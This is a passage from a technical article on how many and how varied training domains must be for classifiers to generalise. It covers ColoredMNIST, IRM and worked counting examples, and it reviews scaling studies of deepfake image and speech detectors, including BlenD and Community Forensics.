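| 192 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 72.9 |

For pooled training, the gap to the 75 percent ceiling shrinks from 8.0 points to 0.6. Most of the improvement comes early, and going from 48 to 192 domains adds only half a point. The researchers used default settings for all methods, which may have put IRM at a disadvantage. Each domain added its own training images, normally 7,000, so the total amount of data grew with the number of domains. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of more domains from the effect of more data, although accuracy also generally rose with the number of domains when the researchers varied the number of images per domain.

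Pooled training does as well as GroupDRO here, but the experiment has only one test domain, so it gives little evidence about the share of domains on which either method fails. On DomainBed, too, carefully tuned pooled training has matched methods designed for new domains. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2026) offers an explanation by deriving a lower bound on the error in new domains. It finds that, under some conditions, pooled training comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate, without any estimate of how far the domains differ. This is consistent with the example of classifiers A and B, because the result is conditional and concerns how fast the error falls. A method can have a nearly optimal rate and still choose B.

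The success on ColoredMNIST depends on how Wang and colleagues drew the domains. In the pooled data, the colour disagrees with the label at a rate equal to the average of p over the training domains. An ideal pooled classifier relies on colour only if this average is below 0.25 or above 0.75, because otherwise the digit's shape predicts the label better. With four random values of p, the average falls below 0.25 or above 0.75 about 8 percent of the time, and with 192 it practically never does. But if all the training domains had values between 0.1 and 0.2, as in the usual version, the average would stay below 0.25 however many domains the developers added. Min-max training would also produce a classifier that relies on colour, because in those domains colour is wrong at most 20 percent of the time, while shape is wrong 25 percent of the time.

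## What counts as diversity in training data

More training domains don't help on ColoredMNIST if colour predicts the label better than shape does in all of them, but two well-chosen domains can be enough under min-max training. Suppose colour always agrees with the label in one domain and never does in the other. A classifier that relies on colour then gets everything wrong in one domain, while a classifier that relies on shape is wrong 25 percent of the time in both. Premise 4 therefore requires variety as well as number. Developers may mean several things by "diverse" training data, and these differ greatly in what they guarantee.

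### Four meanings of diversity

Suppose each response carries one genuine cue to lying and 100 spurious cues, such as length. A spurious cue is intact in a domain if it matches the label on every response there, and broken if it predicts the label no better than a coin toss. Each spurious cue has a 0.1 probability of being broken in each domain, independently across cues and domains. The genuine cue is wrong on 8 percent of responses in every domain.

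Developers who call their training data diverse may mean only that it includes many domains. They may mean coverage, where every domain the detector could meet is close to a training domain. They may mean spread, where the training domains differ from one another in every direction the detector could use. Or they may mean independence, where each spurious cue is unrelated to the label in at least one training domain.

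| Meaning | Condition | Training domains needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Count | There are many domains | No number is enough by itself |
| Coverage | Every possible domain is close to a training domain | About 10³⁰, if each pattern of broken cues is a separate kind of domain |
| Spread | No weighted sum of spurious cues is equally strong in all domains | At least 101 |
| Independence | Each spurious cue is broken in some domain | 73 |

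The coverage figure is 2¹⁰⁰, the number of ways to divide 100 cues into intact and broken ones. The derivations of 73 and 101 follow.

Differences between domains matter here only if they can affect the output of classifiers in the class. Dwork and colleagues give the extreme case, in which all classifiers in the class agree on every item in the domains. The choice between classifiers then makes no difference, however much the domains vary.

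### Exposing a spurious cue

If a spurious cue matches the label in every training domain, the data contain no sign that it is spurious. The training data would be the same if this cue were the genuine one and an equally accurate genuine cue were spurious, so no training method can be used to determine which of them will still work elsewhere. Adding domains helps only if the spurious cue does not match the label in some of them.

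If a cue has a 0.1 probability of breaking in each domain, it holds in all n independent domains with probability 0.9ⁿ. For n = 29 this is 4.7 percent, so the cue breaks in at least one of 29 domains with 95 percent probability. With 100 such cues, the probability that at least one holds in every domain is, by the union bound, at most 100 · 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 73. A hundred times as many cues require about two and a half times as many domains, because n grows with the logarithm of the number of cues. For 4,095 cues, 108 domains keep the bound below 5 percent.

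The calculation depends on the domains being independent. Suppose 100 training domains come from five families, such as image generators derived from five base models, and each cue is either intact or broken throughout a family. The probability that a cue stays intact in all 100 domains is then 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The sample size for this cue is five, and the developers would need 29 families.

Rare breaks are hard to find because a cue that breaks in 1 percent of domains has a 75 percent chance of holding in all 29 domains of a training set. If future domains come from the same distribution, this does little harm, since a detector that relies on the cue fails on only 1 percent of them. But if next year's generators routinely break the cue, the training data will not have shown that it was unreliable.

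A detector can still rely on a spurious cue that fails in some training domains. Each spurious cue is wrong on half the responses in domains where it breaks, but its average error across all domains is about 5 percent, compared with 8 percent for the genuine cue. Pooled training on single cues therefore tends to select a spurious one, however many domains there are. Min-max training selects the genuine cue once every spurious cue has broken in at least one domain, because the worst error is then 50 percent for each spurious cue and 8 percent for the genuine one.

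Even min-max training can fail if the class contains combinations of cues. A majority vote of the 100 spurious cues makes no errors in any domain that breaks fewer than 50 of them, and a domain typically breaks about 10. The vote therefore has zero error in practically every training domain, even though each cue it uses has been exposed. It would also do very well in new domains from the same distribution. It would fail if a single cause, such as a change in the format of the transcripts, broke all the cues together. If cues break independently, the probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but real cues may well have common causes.

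### Combinations of cues and invariant prediction

IRM, one of the methods in the ColoredMNIST experiment, is meant to exclude unstable cues by finding features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the method and distinguishes it from robust learning, which minimises the worst error, as min-max training does. In one of the paper's examples, two training domains have noise levels of 10 and 20. Robust learning gives predictors that work at levels between 10 and 20, whereas IRM gives predictors that work at every level.

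Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many domains this takes. In their model, each genuine feature equals a fixed strength times the label (+1 or −1) plus Gaussian noise. The spurious features have the same form, but their strengths and noise levels can vary arbitrarily between domains. The learner sees the features only after an unknown transformation has mixed them. It has infinitely many examples from each training domain and knows which domain each example came from.

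If the transformation is linear and there are more domains than spurious dimensions, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only genuine features. With fewer domains, its solution relies on spurious features, and a classifier that uses only spurious features can even have a lower training loss than the best one that uses only genuine features.

An example with two spurious cues and two training domains shows why. All noise has a standard deviation of 1, and half the responses are lies.

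1. The first cue has a strength of 3 in domain A and 1 in domain B. The second cue has a strength of 1 in A and 3 in B. Each cue by itself is clearly unstable.
2. Their sum has a strength of 4 in both domains, with the same noise, so it looks exactly like a genuine feature. Used alone, it has an error of 0.2 percent in both. A genuine cue with a strength of 2 has an error of 2.3 percent.
3. In a new domain, both spurious cues have a strength of −1. Their sum now has a strength of −2, and a classifier that uses only this sum is wrong 92 percent of the time.
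4. IRM would keep both the sum and the genuine cue, since both look stable and using both gives the lowest training error. In the new domain their contributions cancel on average, so the resulting predictor is right half the time.

A third training domain shows that the sum is not stable, unless the two strengths happen to add up to 4 there as well. In general, each domain adds one equation that the weights of a stable-looking combination must satisfy. With k spurious cues there are k weights to choose, so unless the cues' strengths are specially aligned, such a combination exists for up to k domains but not for k + 1. Ruling out these combinations therefore takes 101 domains for the 100 cues, and would take 4,096 for a probe with one genuine activation and 4,095 spurious ones.

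The count assumes that IRM enforces stability exactly, but in practice IRM adds a penalty for instability to the training loss. A classifier could use the plain sum of the 100 cues, where each intact cue has a strength of 1 and each broken one has a strength of 0. The sum has a strength of about 90 and noise with a standard deviation of 10, so the classifier would make practically no errors. The penalty for the small differences between domains would therefore be tiny, even with more than 101 domains.

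Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) proved in *Iterative Feature Matching* that a number of domains proportional to the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions can be enough to generalise to unseen domains. In their variant of the model, the covariance matrix of the spurious features' noise also varies between domains in an unstructured way. Their method keeps only features whose whole distribution, given the label, is the same across domains.

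1. Take two domains and k spurious dimensions, and let A be the difference between the two covariance matrices. A weighted sum with weights v has the same variance in both domains only if vᵀAv = 0.
2. Suppose A has p positive and q negative eigenvalues and none equal to zero, so that p + q = k. On the p-dimensional space that belongs to the positive eigenvalues, vᵀAv is above zero for every v except zero. A space of features that all match can therefore have at most k − p dimensions. By the same reasoning with the negative eigenvalues, it has at most k − q.
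3. The smaller of these two limits is at most k/2. Each pair of fresh domains therefore removes at least half of the remaining spurious dimensions. Starting from 4,095, twelve pairs remove them all.

So 24 domains can be enough where 4,096 would otherwise be needed, provided the covariances differ between domains in an unstructured way. If the noise is the same in every domain and only the strengths vary, a combination of spurious features, such as the sum in domains A and B, has exactly the distribution of a genuine feature. No method can then reject it, and the number of domains must exceed the number of spurious dimensions. The choice of method matters too, because Chen and colleagues show that in their variant, IRM and pooled training still need a number of domains proportional to the dimension. A developer relying on the logarithmic count would have to show that the noise in the spurious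 features varies between domains in an unstructured way, and train with a method that uses this variation.

Neither count applies to non-linear detectors. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, when the transformation may be non-linear, some predictor is nearly optimal under IRM's penalised objective and practically identical on the training domains to the best predictor that uses only genuine cues. In any domain whose mean is far enough from the training means, it behaves like a predictor trained on the pooled data, and its accuracy is close to zero if the spurious features are reversed. This is possible because high-dimensional noise places nearly all of a domain's items in a thin shell around its mean, so a non-linear predictor can use the genuine cue inside the training domains' shells and spurious cues everywhere else. Although IRM was meant to work without training domains that roughly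 cover the space of possible domains, it fails in this setting unless they do.

### Task diversity

So far, we have assumed that one genuine cue works in every domain. A weaker assumption is that every domain uses the same small set of features but combines them differently. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) study this case in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*. A shared representation h reduces each input to a few features, and each task j has its own function f_j that turns these features into predictions. The inputs have the same distribution in every task. The learner estimates h from the training tasks, then uses labelled examples from the new task to fit a new function to its features.

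Let the loss of an estimated representation h′ on a task be the extra error that remains when the learner puts the best possible function on top of h′. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every h′,

largest loss on any new task ≤ (average loss on the training tasks)/ν + ε.

The larger ν is, the stronger the evidence that a good result on the training tasks will carry over to new ones. ν is simple to interpret in the linear case with squared error. Suppose there are 10 shared features, uncorrelated and with variance 1, and task j weights them by a unit vector aⱼ.

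1. The loss of h′ on a task with weights a is aᵀMa, where the matrix M depends only on h′ and has no negative eigenvalues.
2. Let C be the average of aⱼaⱼᵀ over the training tasks, and let ν be its smallest eigenvalue. The average training loss is then at least ν times the sum of M's eigenvalues.
3. That sum is at least aᵀMa for any vector a of length 1. The loss on any new task is therefore at most the average training loss divided by ν, and ε is 0.

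The eigenvalues of C add up to 1, so with 10 features ν is at most 0.1. It reaches this value only if the training tasks use all directions equally. An average training loss of 0.002 then limits the loss on any new task to 0.02. If the training tasks hardly use one of the directions and ν is 0.001, the limit is 2, which is vacuous because ignoring the inputs gives a loss of 1. With fewer than 10 training tasks, or with a thousand that don't use the tenth feature, ν is 0. A representation can then drop the tenth feature without any training loss. If a new task depends only on that feature, no number of labels from that task will help, because the representation has discarded the information.

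With a good shared representation, a linear classifier for a new domain needs 11 adjustable values instead of 4,097, so developers can adapt the detector with far fewer labels, though they still need some from the new domain. The theorem gives no error limit for a detector that runs unchanged in a domain nobody has sampled, which is the use detector makers usually advertise.

### Mixtures of training domains

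A much simpler guarantee covers unchanged detectors if the new domain is a mixture of the training domains. Suppose a share πᵢ of its items comes from training domain i. The detector's error on the mixture is then exactly

R(f) = Σ πᵢ · Rᵢ(f),

which is at most its error on the worst training domain. This requires neither a λ nor any assumption about how the training domains are related. Dwork and colleagues mention work by Mohri and colleagues from 2019 that assumes targets of this kind, with limits on the shares, and also trains against the worst case. Min-max training suits this goal because it minimises the error on the worst mixture.

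The guarantee also holds for the false-positive rate and the detection rate, which users care about. At a fixed threshold, each rate on a mixture of domains is a weighted average of the rates on its components. So if the false-positive rate is at most 1 percent in every training domain, it is at most 1 percent in every mixture of them.

AUROC doesn't have this property. Suppose lies score 0.4 and honest responses 0.2 in one domain, and 0.9 and 0.7 in another. The AUROC is 1 in each. In an equal mixture, lies from the first domain score below honest responses from the second. These make up a quarter of all pairs of a lie and an honest response, so the AUROC falls to 0.75. A high AUROC in each training domain therefore doesn't show that one threshold works for customers whose material combines those domains.

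On ColoredMNIST, mixing domains with disagreement rates of 0.1 and 0.2 always gives a rate between 0.1 and 0.2, so the usual test domain, with a rate of 0.9, is not a mixture of the training domains. Domains with rates of 0 and 1 can be mixed to produce any rate, so those two domains are enough for min-max training.

A new image generator may not be a mixture of the training generators. If a share q of its images contains a trace that never occurs in the training domains, every mixture of those domains gives such images zero probability. The total variation distance between the new domain and the nearest mixture is then at least q. The guarantee for mixtures covers images from a changing selection of known generators, but not images from a generator released after training.

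Some bounds add a term for the distance between the new domain and a mixture of the training domains. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026), for example, bounds the target error by the weighted training error, the divergence between the mixture and the target, the largest divergence between any two training domains, and a joint error. It counts differences in the inputs separately from differences in the labels given the inputs. The term for divergence between training domains is odd because it loosens the bound as the training data become more varied. It is also unnecessary when the target is a mixture of the training domains, as the exact formula above shows.

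Developers could shrink that term by learning features that make the training domains look alike, but this carries the same risk as aligning a source with a target. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a single classifier is nearly perfect on two training domains, but once the features make the domains coincide, they have opposite labels at every point. The developers would at least notice this, because both domains have labels.

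### Coverage

Coverage extends the guarantee to domains that are close to a training domain but are not mixtures of training domains. If every classifier's error on the new domain is within r of its error on some particular training domain, then its error on the new domain is at most its error on that training domain plus r. According to Dwork and colleagues, an algorithm that Deng and colleagues published in 2020 has guarantees for unseen domains only if every possible domain is close to a training domain, as measured by divergence.

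Random sampling is a slow way to cover every kind of domain, even when there are few kinds. Suppose all generators fall into twelve equally common groups, each close to one reference generator. By the union bound, a random sample of 63 generators includes a member of every group with at least 95 percent probability. If one group makes up only 1 percent of generators, it takes a sample of 299 to include a member of that group alone with the same probability.

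Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, call domain generalisation infeasible without restrictions on the target. Their coverage assumption requires the density of every domain to be close to that of a common reference, the average of all domains. Let w(x) be the probability of an item x in a domain divided by its probability in the reference. For each domain considered, they average w² over the reference, and their constant C is the largest of these averages. The same average squared weight determines the effective sample size in importance weighting.

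A low average error guarantees less about any single domain as C grows. If each item has the same label in every domain, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error on each domain to √(C · average error). With an average error of 1 percent, the error on a single domain can be up to 20 percent if C = 4, and up to 100 percent if C = 100. A domain that makes up 1 percent of the average and shares no items with the rest has C = 100, and all of the detector's errors could fall in that domain. If a new domain contains items that the reference never produces, C is infinite.

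### Spread among the training domains

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large differences between training domains make even pooled training approach a predictor that works everywhere. Their first theorem is meant to limit the share of training domains on which a classifier is far from the true labelling rule. The limit is

1 − (α + ln 2)/ln(E − 1) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2E)),

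where E is the number of domains and α is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two of them.

The theorem is false as stated. It covers any classifier in the class, including one that reverses every label. If 1,001 nearly identical domains share a labelling rule, their divergences are close to zero, so every positive α is a valid upper limit, and the theorem permits values up to ln 500. With α = ln 500 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 0.04, but the reversed classifier is far from the true rule on all 1,001 domains. The expression before the square root looks like Fano's inequality, a standard lower limit on error, but the theorem uses it as an upper limit. A separate problem is that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite when one domain contains items that another cannot produce, which is likely with different image generators. Zheng later called the theorem's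 reliance on this divergence a strong assumption.

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Zheng and Teng trained classifiers on two ColoredMNIST domains at a time and tested them at a disagreement rate of 0.9. Pooled training reached 28.3 percent test accuracy with training rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and 49.5 percent with rates of 0.1 and 0.5. IRM improved more between the same pairs of rates, from 15.2 to 57.4 percent. When they kept one rate at 0.1 and widened the gap between the two from 0.1 to 0.55, the accuracy of pooled training rose from 28 to 56 percent, with one small dip.

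They attribute the improvement to the larger gap between the domains, but the average rate also rose from 0.15 to 0.30. An ideal pooled classifier stops relying on colour once this average exceeds 0.25. Rates of 0 and 0.4 would have the same gap as 0.1 and 0.5, but their average is 0.2, so the classifier would still rely on colour. If both domains had a rate of 0.3, there would be no gap, but the classifier would use shape.

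The regression experiment has the same weakness. One input is a spurious, noisy copy of the outcome. The variance of its noise is 1, 2 and 3 across three training domains, or 1 to 30 across thirty. Pooled regression gives this input a weight of 1/(1 + average variance), which is 0.33 with three domains and 0.06 with thirty. The weight would also be 0.06 if all thirty domains had a variance of 15.5.

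For pooled training, these experiments support diversity in the sense that the spurious cue is independent of the label on average over the data, but they give no separate evidence for spread. For IRM, differences between domains matter in themselves, because it can reject colour only if the rate at which colour and label disagree varies between domains.

### What developers can measure

Before claiming diversity, developers can group their training domains into families by origin and report the number of independent families alongside the number of domains. They can also list the spurious cues they are worried about and measure how well each one predicts the label in each family. If a cue chosen in advance predicts the label in all n independent families, then with 95 percent confidence it fails to do so in at most about 3/n of all families. For 29 families this is about 10 percent. This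 bound applies only to families from the same source as the training data.

To check combinations of cues, developers can record the strength of every candidate feature in every domain and count the independent directions the results span. Ten domains span at most ten directions. With 4,096 activations, unless the strengths are specially aligned, some weighted sums will separate lies from honest responses by exactly the same amount in all ten domains, and developers can't tell from the data which of these sums are genuine. A developer with ten domains needs some other reason to believe that only a few directions matter.

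Developers can check coverage within the training data by setting aside each domain in turn and training a domain classifier to tell its items from those of all the other domains combined. If the classifier is right nearly every time for every domain, the others don't cover any of them in this sense. As in the comparison of two domains, this result may be a false alarm.

Without data from the new domain, developers can't know how far it is from the nearest mixture of training domains, how often its labels follow a different rule, or which cues fail together there. Unlabelled items from the new domain would help them estimate the distance, but not the labelling rule. Zhang and colleagues use "adaptivity gap" for the error that a training domain's true labelling rule would make on the target domain, and consider it almost impossible to identify without target samples. Zheng likewise concedes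 that nothing can be done during training about the term in his bound for the distance between training and target domains.

Developers who can name the cues can build one domain in which lies and honest responses match in length and every other listed respect, instead of relying on random domains to break the cues. A single domain in which all 100 cues are independent coin tosses exposes each cue, as 73 random domains probably would. It also exposes the cues' majority vote, which the random domains would almost certainly not expose. In pooled training, that domain would still need enough weight to outweigh the others, and a cue that nobody listed may still match the label there.

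## Evidence from detectors of synthetic images and speech

Developers of deepfake detectors can add a training domain by running another generator, so their field is well suited to comparing the theory with measurements. Some of their datasets now contain output from dozens or even thousands of generators, compared with three to six domains in the DomainBed datasets. Researchers have used these datasets to measure how errors on unfamiliar material change as the number of training domains grows.

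### Adding real sources and deepfake methods

For *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection* (2025), Wang, Cai and colleagues assembled 5.8 million real face images from 51 existing datasets and 8.8 million fake ones made with 102 methods. The methods swap faces, transfer one person's expressions to another, edit features such as age, animate a mouth to match speech, or generate whole faces. The researchers reserved five of the real datasets and 14 of the methods for testing.

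The researchers call each source of real images a domain. In learning theory, a domain includes both the real and the fake images, so the study separately varies the sources of real images and the methods of generating fake ones. To vary the sources, the researchers combined random subsets of the 46 training sources with all the fake training images. To vary the methods, they combined random subsets of the 88 training methods with all the real training images. They drew ten subsets of each size and trained a new detector, an image network with 86 million parameters, on each resulting training set.

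They tested every detector on the held-out part of their own dataset and on six public benchmarks released between 2019 and 2024. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all seven datasets.

| Varied | Number in training | Mean AUROC over ten subsets | Worst and best subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sources | 5 | 0.686 | 0.593–0.765 |
| Real sources | 8 | 0.708 | 0.603–0.771 |
| Real sources | 11 | 0.765 | 0.708–0.820 |
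| Real sources | 16 | 0.798 | 0.676–0.856 |
| Real sources | 23 | 0.840 | 0.814–0.864 |
| Real sources | 32 | 0.857 | 0.808–0.874 |
| Methods | 11 | 0.760 | 0.723–0.806 |
| Methods | 16 | 0.772 | 0.731–0.815 |
| Methods | 22 | 0.803 | 0.765–0.840 |
| Methods | 32 | 0.829 | 0.814–0.850 |
| Methods | 45 | 0.851 | 0.831–0.869 |
| Methods | 64 | 0.873 | 0.857–0.882 |
| Both | 46 sources, 88 methods | 0.886 (one detector) | – |

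Taking 1 − AUROC as the error, Wang and colleagues found that it falls roughly as a power of the number N:

1 − AUROC = 0.729 · N^−0.476 for N real sources,

1 − AUROC = 0.618 · N^−0.375 for N methods.

The two formulas account for 98 and 99 percent of the variation in the means. A mean AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a left side of 0.05, and solving for N then gives about 280 real sources or 820 methods. The paper's figures are about 300 and 700. The figure of 700 methods is somewhat low, since the formula gives a mean AUROC of 0.947 at that point. The curve is so flat there that raising the mean by another 0.003 to reach 0.95 takes more than 100 further methods.

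These gains come from variety, not the extra images. When the researchers kept every source but only a random tenth of the real images, the AUROC fell from 0.886 to 0.879. With a tenth of the fake images, it fell to 0.876. Keeping only 5 of the 46 real sources, also about a tenth, lowered it to 0.686. They also varied the total number of images while keeping all sources and methods, and the best-fitting curve levelled off at an AUROC of 0.888. The full dataset is already close to that level, so more images of the same kinds would hardly help.

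### Comparison with the theory

According to these formulas, halving the error takes 4.3 times as many real sources or 6.3 times as many methods. These figures are compatible with a lower bound by a different team, Wang, Wu and Zhang, which gives factors of at least two or four, but the similarity may be a coincidence. Their bound doesn't cover so few training domains, and it concerns only excess error, whereas the deepfake curves describe the whole ranking error on seven benchmarks that the researchers chose.

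The more informative result is that the detectors improve at all with so few domains. Dwork and colleagues constructed families of domains in which even a linear probe needs thousands of training domains, and a network with 86 million parameters defines a much richer class of functions. Real deepfakes are evidently far from this worst case, but developers cannot use the theory to work out how far, because nobody has computed the domain shattering dimension for such a class.

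The spread in AUROC between subsets fits the argument that the diversity of sources matters as well as their number. The best detector with 11 real sources had a higher AUROC than the worst with 32. The spread shrinks for larger subsets, partly because they overlap more. Two random subsets of 32 from a pool of 46 share about 22 sources on average, so ten such subsets are not independent samples of the world's image sources.

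### Why a fitted curve is a forecast

The two curves only summarise a few averages, unlike a generalisation bound. Wang and colleagues call them descriptive and specific to their network, data and training methods. A developer who uses them to plan data collection is making a forecast that may or may not hold.

The average hides large differences between the test sets, which is one reason for caution. The detector trained on everything had an AUROC of 0.980 on the 2024 benchmark DF40, but only 0.793 on the 2019 benchmark DeepFakeDetection. As the number of real sources rose from 5 to 46, the error fell by a factor of about 12 on DF40 but by a factor of less than 2 on DeepFakeDetection. A power law fitted to the DeepFakeDetection results alone has an exponent of about 0.25. By that curve, an AUROC of 0.95 on this benchmark would take about 16,000 real sources instead of 280.

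The forecast also extends to six times as many real sources as the researchers had. Within the range of the data, different curves can fit about equally well. For example,

1 − AUROC = 0.05 + 0.863 · N^−0.654

explains about 97 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the mean error, compared with 98 percent for the published formula. For an AUROC of 0.90, the two curves give similar answers, 78 and 65 real sources. But the curve with the constant never reaches 0.95, however many sources the developers add. The data don't favour this constant over zero, but they come from too narrow a range to rule it out.

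Finally, the forecast depends on future fakes resembling past ones about as much as the test sets resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing FaceForensics++, a widely used 2019 dataset that contributed one real source and four methods, from training. If both effects combine, the two formulas predict a drop of about 0.003 in mean AUROC, but it fell by 0.017. Nearly all the loss was on older benchmarks. On Celeb-DF V2, from 2020, the AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.868, while on DF40 it hardly changed.

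A detector trained on a small dataset can do well on test sets that closely resemble it. ForgeryNet, a dataset from 2021, has 4 real sources for training and 15 forgery methods. A detector trained on it did about as well on the three oldest benchmarks as one trained on all 46 real sources and 88 methods. On DeepFakeFace, which contains more recent fakes, its AUROC was 0.687, compared with 0.909 for the detector trained on the larger set. Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling is not enough, and that plain real-or-fake training may not generalise to completely different methods that appear in the future.

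Even if the forecast is right, a mean AUROC of 0.95 may not be good enough. The researchers also fitted curves to the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real images flagged equals the share of fakes missed. At 280 real sources, the fitted rate is about 10.6 percent. If 1 percent of the images on a platform were fake and the detector ran at this threshold, about 92 percent of the images it flagged would be real. On the same curve, the rate falls to 1 percent at nearly half a million real sources.

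### Thousands of related generators

*Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024) uses many more than 102 generators. Its dataset has 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators, of which 4,763 were downloaded from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. All of these downloaded generators appear to be latent diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise from a compressed representation. Many are adaptations of one popular model, Stable Diffusion.

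Park and Owens kept the training set at 100,000 generated images and varied how many of the downloaded models supplied them, from 3 to 3,333, to separate the effect of more generators from that of more images. Performance rose steadily up to about 1,000 generators and then began to level off. It also rose on images from architectures absent from the training data, such as generative adversarial networks, an older design.

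The gain across architectures was incomplete, however. A classifier trained on 19 generators, hand-picked to cover several architectures, did better on images from commercial generators than the classifier trained on the thousands of latent diffusion models. A classifier trained on both sets did better still. This fits the earlier point about families of domains. Thousands of adaptations of a few base models add some variety, for instance in image processing and content, but the levelling off suggests that they amount to far fewer independent domains.

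Training on more generators seems to help particularly with choosing a threshold. Park and Owens also compared a classifier trained on images from 1,000 random generators with one trained on images from the 10 most popular. The first was better for every number of images they tried, and its lead was larger in accuracy, which depends on a threshold, than in mean average precision, which depends only on the ranking. Their best classifier had a mean average precision of 0.991 but an accuracy of only 92.5 percent on 21 generators that were not in its training data. They do not intend the dataset for training classifiers for direct use in practice, and they consider error rates still too high for many important applications.

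### Sources and generators in speech

In image detection, adding real sources or generation methods to the training data reduces the ranking error. Experiments on speech detectors suggest that the two can affect the threshold differently. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) trained detectors on up to 8 sources of real speech, each with fakes from 4 generators. In another experiment, they kept two sources fixed and used fakes based on them from up to 16 generators. They trained three detectors per condition, on different random combinations where possible, and tested them on ten datasets from outside the training domains.

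For the same total amount of data, taking an eighth from each of eight sources gave clearly better results than using one source. With 16 generators, 2,500 samples from each were enough for the best overall result.

More sources consistently lowered the equal error rate but sometimes reduced accuracy at the fixed threshold of 0.5. More generators raised accuracy at that threshold but affected the equal error rate less consistently. Huang and colleagues hypothesise that varied real speech helps a detector separate real from fake, while varied fakes help it recognise a fake with confidence. Whatever the cause, developers who track only a threshold-free measure, such as the equal error rate, may miss the loss of accuracy.

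The study also reports a power law, for the harmonic mean of the equal error rate and the share of wrong verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. The smaller of the two values has more influence on this mean. If the equal error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent while wrong verdicts rise from 20 to 30 percent, the mean improves from 13.3 to 8.6 percent. The measure can therefore improve smoothly while the detector makes more mistakes in use. The curves cover at most 8 sources and 16 generators, a smaller range than in the image studies.

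*Scaling Laws in Model Fine-tuning for Audio DeepFake Detection*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, varied the size of the detector and the amount of training data. Larger detectors needed fewer examples and generalised better overall. But the gains were much smaller for other languages and for speech synthesisers that were not in the training data, and gaps in error remained at the largest scales. Wang and colleagues found a similar levelling off when they added images without adding sources or methods.

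### A detector trained without deepfakes

Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, trained a detector, BlenD, with no generation methods in its training data. It did well, although by the curve for methods a detector trained on few of them should do badly. BlenD was trained on 25,000 real faces from 50 of the real sources that Wang and colleagues had collected. For each real face, a program made a pseudo-fake by slightly altering a copy of the image and blending the copy's face back into the original. BlenD's mean AUROC on 15 deepfake datasets was 91.3 percent, compared with 90.4 percent for the best earlier detector in the comparison, which was trained on the fakes in FaceForensics++.

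This works because many deepfakes are composites. The last step in making them is alpha blending, which computes each pixel as

m · (inserted face) + (1 − m) · (original image),

where the mask m is 1 inside the face, 0 outside and often in between at the edge. This leaves small mismatches at the boundary, which a detector can learn to find whatever generator produced the face.

Yermakov and colleagues tested whether other detectors rely on the same cue. Two detectors trained on FaceForensics++ without any pseudo-fakes separated pseudo-fakes from real images with a mean AUROC above 97 percent. The researchers then added 720 pseudo-fakes to a detector's FaceForensics++ training data. Labelling them as fake raised the detector's mean AUROC on the test datasets from 89.3 to 91.1 percent, and labelling them as real lowered it to 82.8 percent. In a further test, the researchers brightened the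 face in real videos by 10 percent, leaving a sharp edge. One leading detector distinguished these videos from untouched ones almost perfectly, although no generator had been involved.

BlenD was trained without deepfakes, but the researchers chose its final version by its AUROC on a validation set that included 4,474 fake videos. These came from the training and validation parts of four datasets whose test parts are among the 15, so those four are not strictly held-out domains. BlenD still leads on the other 11 datasets, with a mean AUROC of 93.5 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for the best earlier detector.

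BlenD also shows that an extrapolated curve can mislead badly. On DeepFakeDetection, where the fitted curve implied that about 16,000 real sources were needed, BlenD reached an AUROC of 97.1 percent with only 50 real sources. The two results aren't directly comparable, because BlenD starts from a larger pre-trained network and averages its scores over 32 frames of each video. On Celeb-DF V2, its AUROC of 90.0 percent was slightly below that of Wang and colleagues' detector. Still, knowing which cue to look for can evidently replace many training domains.

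But blending is a spurious cue in the sense used earlier, since fakes without a pasted face don't have it. BlenD's AUROC was 55.0 percent on videos from LivePortrait and 62.3 percent on videos from MEMO, two methods that animate a face without pasting it back. It was 71.5 percent on wholly synthetic faces in RedFace, a 2025 dataset. A mean over 15 datasets that mostly contain composites gives little weight to such failures, and for this cue the 15 datasets count as far fewer than 15 independent domains.

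Three of the detectors trained on FaceForensics++ did worse than chance on the wholly synthetic faces, with AUROCs between 23.9 and 30.4 percent. At 23.9 percent, a detector rates the real image as more likely to be fake in about three of every four pairs of one real and one fake image. The lack of a blended edge could explain an AUROC near 50 percent, but not one this low, so some other feature that these detectors associate with fakes must be more common in the real images. For these detectors, an ordinary benchmark was close to a domain with reversed cues, so the lower bounds on the number of training domains, which use such domains, are less artificial than they may look.

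### More data and a lower score

*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), by the GuangJian Team at the technology company Ant Group, contains a result that seems to directly contradict the scaling curves. The team built one detector for face forgeries, generated images, altered documents and edited photographs. In one experiment, they added about 14 million samples from Wang and colleagues' dataset to their 2.3 million face-forgery samples. The detector's AUROC on public deepfake benchmarks fell by 4.9 percent in relative terms, which would take an AUROC of 0.95 to about 0.90.

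The added samples must include several million real images, because the dataset contains only 8.8 million fakes. They brought many new sources and methods, so variety increased along with the number of images. Unlike in the scaling studies, the team did not draw random subsets or hold the amount of data constant. They also did not mention repeating the experiment, so it is unclear how much the score varies between training runs.

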